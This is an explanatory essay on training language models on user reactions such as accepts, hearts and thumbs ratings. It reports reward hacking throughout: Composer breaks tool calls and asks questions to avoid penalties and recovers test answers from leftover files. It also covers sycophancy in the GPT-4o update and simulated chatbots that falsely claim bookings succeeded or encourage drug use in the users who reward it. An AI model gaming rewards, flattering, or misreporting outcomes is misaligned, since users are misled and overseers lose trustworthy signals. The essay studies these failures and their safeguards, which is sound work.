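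Using acceptance to choose outputs for review requires only that users accept correct outputs more often than wrong ones. In the example, 75 of the 110 outputs that users didn't accept were wrong, so a reviewer who starts with the unaccepted outputs finds about 68 errors per 100, compared with 30 in a random sample. The other 75 errors are among the accepted outputs, so the reviewer should also spend some time checking a random sample of them.

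To compare two versions of a model, the developer should assign users to them at random, keep the interface the same, and label outputs from both. Detecting a small difference takes many labels. Suppose one version is 70% accurate and the other 75%, with $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.5$ for both. By the formulas of Chen, Guo and Li, detecting the difference with 80% probability at the 5% significance level takes about 1,250 labels per version, or about 1,010 with a very large log.

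Certifying accuracy requires a random sample of the outputs the certificate will cover, labelled by judges who haven't seen how users reacted. Logged reactions can narrow the margin of error but can't replace these labels. To claim with 95% confidence that at least 99% of outputs are correct, a developer needs about 300 labelled outputs with no errors, or about 470 with one error.

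## Training on user behaviour and the gaming that follows

An audit measures how often users accept correct outputs and how often they accept wrong ones, for one version of a model. If the company then trains the model on those accepts, both rates can change. Reinforcement learning makes a behaviour more likely if it received a higher reward, whatever the reason for that reward. A model rewarded for accepts can get more of them by being right more often or by making mistakes that more users accept.

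We can compare the two by differentiating the accept-rate equation, $a = ps + (1-p)f$:

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial p} = s - f, \qquad \frac{\partial a}{\partial f} = 1 - p.$$

In the first example, with $p = 0.7$, $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$, an extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.6 points to the accept rate, and an extra point of $f$ adds 0.3. But on tasks where only 30% of outputs are correct, an extra point of $f$ adds 0.7, so the incentive to persuade is strongest on the tasks where the model is least accurate. This incentive also grows relative to the incentive to be right as $f$ rises, because $s - f$ shrinks. Once $f$ reaches 0.6, an extra point of accuracy and an extra point of $f$ each add 0.3 points, even at 70% accuracy.

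The equation doesn't show which change is easier to learn. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, approval of wrong answers rose a lot and correctness barely changed.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Jackson and colleagues set out the steps by which Cursor trains Composer on users' reactions:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to users.
2. The editor records how they respond, and Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions.
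3. Software turns the reactions into rewards.
4. Cursor calculates how to adjust the model's weights and updates them.
5. The new checkpoint goes through a set of evaluations, including the company's own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
6. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the training "on-policy", meaning that the data comes from the model being trained or a nearly identical one. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

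In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, agent edits that persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no margins of error. The training reward is also based on reactions like persistence and follow-ups, so the test confirms that the training changes how real users react but isn't an independent check on correctness.

If persistence works like an accept in the first example and the 2.28% is a relative increase, the accept rate would rise from 72% to 73.6%. Either a rise in accuracy from 70% to 72.7% or a rise in $f$ from 0.30 to 0.355 would produce that increase. Faster responses may explain some of the fall in complaints. The evaluations in step 5 offer some protection, but a checkpoint that was more persuasive than the last one and just as accurate would pass them.

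### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Jackson and colleagues also report two cases of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Composer has to call tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, so it received no negative reward for them.

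Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure scores -1. On a task the model fails 80% of the time, an honest attempt scores $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$ on average, while a discarded example scores 0. Broken calls can therefore become more common even if training never rewards them. Penalising failed attempts makes valid calls on hard tasks less likely, and because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, other responses must become more likely.

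The missing examples would also have made the agent look better. An agent that completes 90% of 50 easy tasks and 20% of 50 hard ones completes 55 out of 100 if it tries them all. If it breaks its tool calls on all the hard ones, it completes only 45, but the remaining data shows a 90% success rate. This is the same error as treating silence as missing data, except that here the model's own behaviour determines which data is missing. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

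The second hack was harder to fix. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Nothing in the original reward reversed this incentive, and Composer's editing rate fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

The gap is similar, since the reward covered the edits but didn't penalise leaving the work undone. But a broken tool call is always a failure, while a clarifying question is sometimes the right response, so penalising every question would produce an agent that edits before the request is clear. Scoring the whole task would be better than scoring each message. A question was probably worth asking if the user answers it and then keeps the edit, but probably not if the user answers three questions and then writes the code by hand.

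### Are real users harder to fool?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users, but harder to get away with. In a simulated environment, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want to get something done and are "less forgiving", so each attempted hack helps reveal a problem, much as a bug report would.

Both of Cursor's reward hacks happened with real users, though. People presumably noticed when the agent kept asking questions, but the reward didn't reflect their annoyance, and Cursor found the problem by monitoring the editing rate. The argument also assumes that the reward accurately captures what users want, which is in doubt.

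The signal from user behaviour is weakest for errors users can't see. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, ran small Qwen models through days of simulated work and fine-tuned them each night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. A separate model chose those attempts from the user's reaction, without seeing the result. In one setting, a simulated shopper knew whether the purchase was right. In the other, a simulated customer asked an agent to change bookings or orders, and the outcome was in a database the customer couldn't see.

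The customers often thanked the agent sincerely after it failed. The separate model read their thanks correctly, and 80% of the conversations it selected for training were failures. Over 30 days, the larger of the two agents went from completing 23% of the test tasks to 4%.

False successes in the training data don't explain all of the decline. The same agent also got worse, from 23% to 13%, when Kongsilp trained it only on true successes. With three runs of each kind, the difference between that 13% and the 4% from training on reactions was not statistically significant. The contrast was clearer on airline tasks, where agents trained on true successes finished at 35% and those trained on reactions at 2%.

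Training on reactions worked better in the shop, where the user could see the outcome, but only if the separate model could distinguish politeness from approval. An early version gave its top score to a shopper who thanked the agent for trying and left with nothing. Three of the five agents trained with that version collapsed on the first night. For two weeks, a stricter version kept four out of five agents close to those trained on true outcomes. The agents then slowly lost what they had learned, possibly because the stricter version accepted only about two reactions a day, though Kongsilp isn't sure that was the cause.

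Programmers can see more than these customers because they can run the code. But Composer currently gets its feedback within about an hour of suggesting an edit, and a bug as rarely triggered as the payment error mentioned earlier probably won't appear by then. In that case, the programmer is in much the same position as the customer without access to the database.

### Training on hearts

Meta has published a more detailed account of training on user reactions, though the reward it describes has little to do with correctness. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart, called a Love reaction, to a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these hearts, then used it alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety to train a version of Llama 3. They tested three weights for the heart reward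 on live users, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000.

The chatbot's goodbyes were a reward hack. People tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. Goodbyes had been a sign that a conversation had gone well, and the chatbot learned to produce them. The most heavily trained version responded to a user's gibberish with repeated goodbyes. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. A developer who counted it as a success when users left quietly might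 have seen this as a further improvement.

Han and colleagues had guarded against a better-known hack, writing longer answers, by making sure that the predicted hearts depended little on length. The average length of replies changed by no more than 2%, but the training led to a different hack.

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users. But the model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and the researchers considered it useful only for tone and style. As in the Baidu tests, a model that predicted users' behaviour well did not necessarily recognise good answers.

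The labels are also a problem, because every reply without a heart counted as a negative example. About 99.9% of replies get no heart, and most of those users had probably just not reacted. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) addresses this by treating a reaction, such as copying an answer, as the result of both liking the answer and being moved to react. This has the same form as the click models, in which a click requires both examination and attraction. The method can stop a reward model from treating every unmarked answer as bad, but it still estimates whether users like an answer rather than whether it is correct.

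### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, and began to withdraw it three days after the rollout finished. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company says these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

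When a reward for predicted thumbs ratings is added to the main reward, a modest change in the weights can reverse which answer training favours, even if the main reward stays the same. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the main reward and 0.5 higher on predicted thumbs ratings (both numbers are invented). If the thumbs reward makes up 20% of the total, the flattering answer scores lower overall, since $0.8 \times (-0.2) + 0.2 \times 0.5 = -0.06$. At 30%, it scores 0.01 higher.

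OpenAI's checks before the release mostly looked good. Its offline evaluations didn't measure sycophancy, and the users in the A/B test liked the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with current and former employees, reports that the chosen version had won the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that this version was too eager to validate people and keep them talking.

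Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams found a single cause of the problem, too much weight on exchanges that users had liked, whereas OpenAI attributed it in its own post to a combination of changes. Either way, the A/B test was a poor check on a model trained on user approval because the test also measured user approval. The testers who noticed the problem were judging the model by a standard that wasn't part of the reward.

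Going back to the previous version didn't remove the problem entirely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included the version the company had gone back to. Comparing a model with the previous one can miss a change that has built up over several updates.

### Manipulation aimed at a few users

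A simulated experiment had given some warning of this the year before. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training, talk to users played by other language models. They trained it on the conversations that got especially good or bad ratings, then repeated the process.

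In one setting, the chatbot had to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and gave bad ratings if the chatbot mentioned it. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

Another setting resembled therapy, with users who were tempted by things like drugs or violence. Only 2% would reward the chatbot for encouraging the habit. The chatbot learned to recognise that 2% from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The descriptions at first hinted at gullibility, but the result also held without such hints.

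Gaming can develop even if it works on only a few users, because training can adjust the response to each kind of conversation separately. Gaming this rare is hard to find. Suppose that in the first example, $f$ rises from 0.3 to 0.9 for 2% of users and stays the same for the rest. The overall $f$ rises only to 0.312, and the accept rate by less than 0.4 points. A random audit of 500 outputs would include about ten from these users, of which about three would be wrong.

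Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change too. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Williams and colleagues then mixed ordinary safety data into the training. Even when this made up as much as 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the benchmark scores.

They also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead more often discouraged people from making them, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The second model had trouble identifying this as harmful.

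The experiment shows what models can learn if some users reward bad behaviour. It can't show how many real people would, because the simulated users were designed to do so. The models are also old and small, although the same pattern appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

### Learning from repeated requests

Some newer systems adapt to individual users on purpose. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a personal agent while its owner uses it. A judge model reads each new message and rates the previous response as good, bad or neither, counting a repeated request as dissatisfaction. If the message contains a correction, the judge also turns it into a short hint. The system then trains the agent to respond more as it would have with the hint, even when no hint is given.

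The agent learned simulated users' preferences in an average of 10.3 sessions with both signals, 14.1 with votes alone and 29.7 with hints alone. But these preferences were about style. A student wanted homework that didn't look as if an AI had written it, a teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!" The tasks were school mathematics problems with known answers, but an agent passed the test by matching the style, whether or not the mathematics was right. Such an agent could learn a user's mistaken correction just as quickly.

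*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) similarly found that an agent improved by learning from shoppers' behaviour and from their corrections in conversation, and that the two complemented each other. Shopping suits such methods because whether a recommendation is right depends in large part on whether the shopper wants the product, so satisfaction is close to correctness.

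### What each safeguard catches

Counting missing outcomes protects against evasion. If Cursor had given every task a result from the start, including those that ended in a broken tool call or a question, neither hack would have increased the reward. Counting them doesn't protect against persuasive errors, because the log already records those as accepts.

Delaying the reward gives users time to discover errors. A traveller who wrongly believes that a chatbot has booked a flight will find out by the time they reach the airport. *RLHS* (2025) applies this idea in simulation. After a user acts on a chatbot's advice, such as by buying something, a model simulates the result, and the user gives feedback only after seeing it. This reduces the reward for raising false expectations.

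In a live product, waiting for later evidence conflicts with fast training. If Cursor deployed a new checkpoint every five hours and waited a week to see whether code survived, the rewards would apply to a model about 34 checkpoints old. As with the ratings of Claude, a later measure helps only if it reflects consequences. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the rollback, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Yet the withdrawn version had also done better on daily returns, a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, because people liked it.

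Independent tests of correctness can catch persuasive errors because their results don't depend on how the answer reads. *CARE* (2026), a system for training customer-service agents in live use, identifies failures from what happened in the business's records and from evidence that reviewers have independently checked. It trains the model only on failures the model caused. Checking the records would address the main problem in Kongsilp's experiment, where the customers couldn't see the database but the company could.

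Models can game tests as well. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which the company deleted a feature from a codebase and rewarded the agent for rebuilding it, with tests to check the result. In one case, the agent inferred the deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a programming interface. The tests passed, but the agent had partly recovered the answer instead of working it out. Cursor found these cases with separate monitoring tools. Users' reactions are unlikely to reveal a hack like this, but they can reveal some problems that tests are likely to miss, such as an agent asking too many questions.

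Correct training examples can also be unbalanced. When Kongsilp trained the customer-service agents only on true successes, about three quarters of the examples came from airline tasks, where the agents succeeded most often. The larger agent got better at airline tasks and worse at the others.

Limits on optimisation work differently, because they reduce all changes, good and bad. The usual method is to subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the model before training. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, the best policy under the standard (KL) penalty is

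$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose a chatbot that has failed to make a booking admits it 99% of the time and bluffs 1% of the time. Users accept 90% of bluffs and 30% of admissions, so bluffing earns 0.6 more reward on average. With a penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of a bluff by $e^6 \approx 400$, and the chatbot ends up bluffing 80% of the time. With $\beta = 0.3$, it bluffs 7% of the time, but the stronger penalty would equally hold back a useful new skill that earned the same extra reward. The formula doesn't depend on how common the prompt is, which fits the finding that 2% of users were enough.

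Meta's results show the same trade-off. At the lower weight on hearts, Han and colleagues saw no repetitive farewells, but the share of replies containing "bye" still almost tripled. As a more selective limit, they suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high.

The remaining safeguard is a labelled sample that is kept out of training. It can show whether accuracy is rising along with the accept rate or only $f$ is rising, even when the errors are of a kind nobody thought to penalise. Auditing every checkpoint would be expensive, because a five-hour loop produces almost five a day, and labelling 500 outputs from each would take about 2,400 labels daily. A company could instead label a smaller random sample each day and compare accuracy with the accept rate over weeks. It should also compare against a fixed older model, to catch slow changes that are too small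 to notice from one version to the next, and take extra samples from groups of users who may be easier to mislead.

Even a sample that stays out of training loses some of its value if the company uses it to choose between checkpoints. Suppose 20 checkpoints are all 70% accurate, and each gets its own sample of 500 labels. By luck alone, the highest-scoring one will appear almost four points more accurate than it is. A fresh sample, labelled after the choice, gives an unbiased figure.
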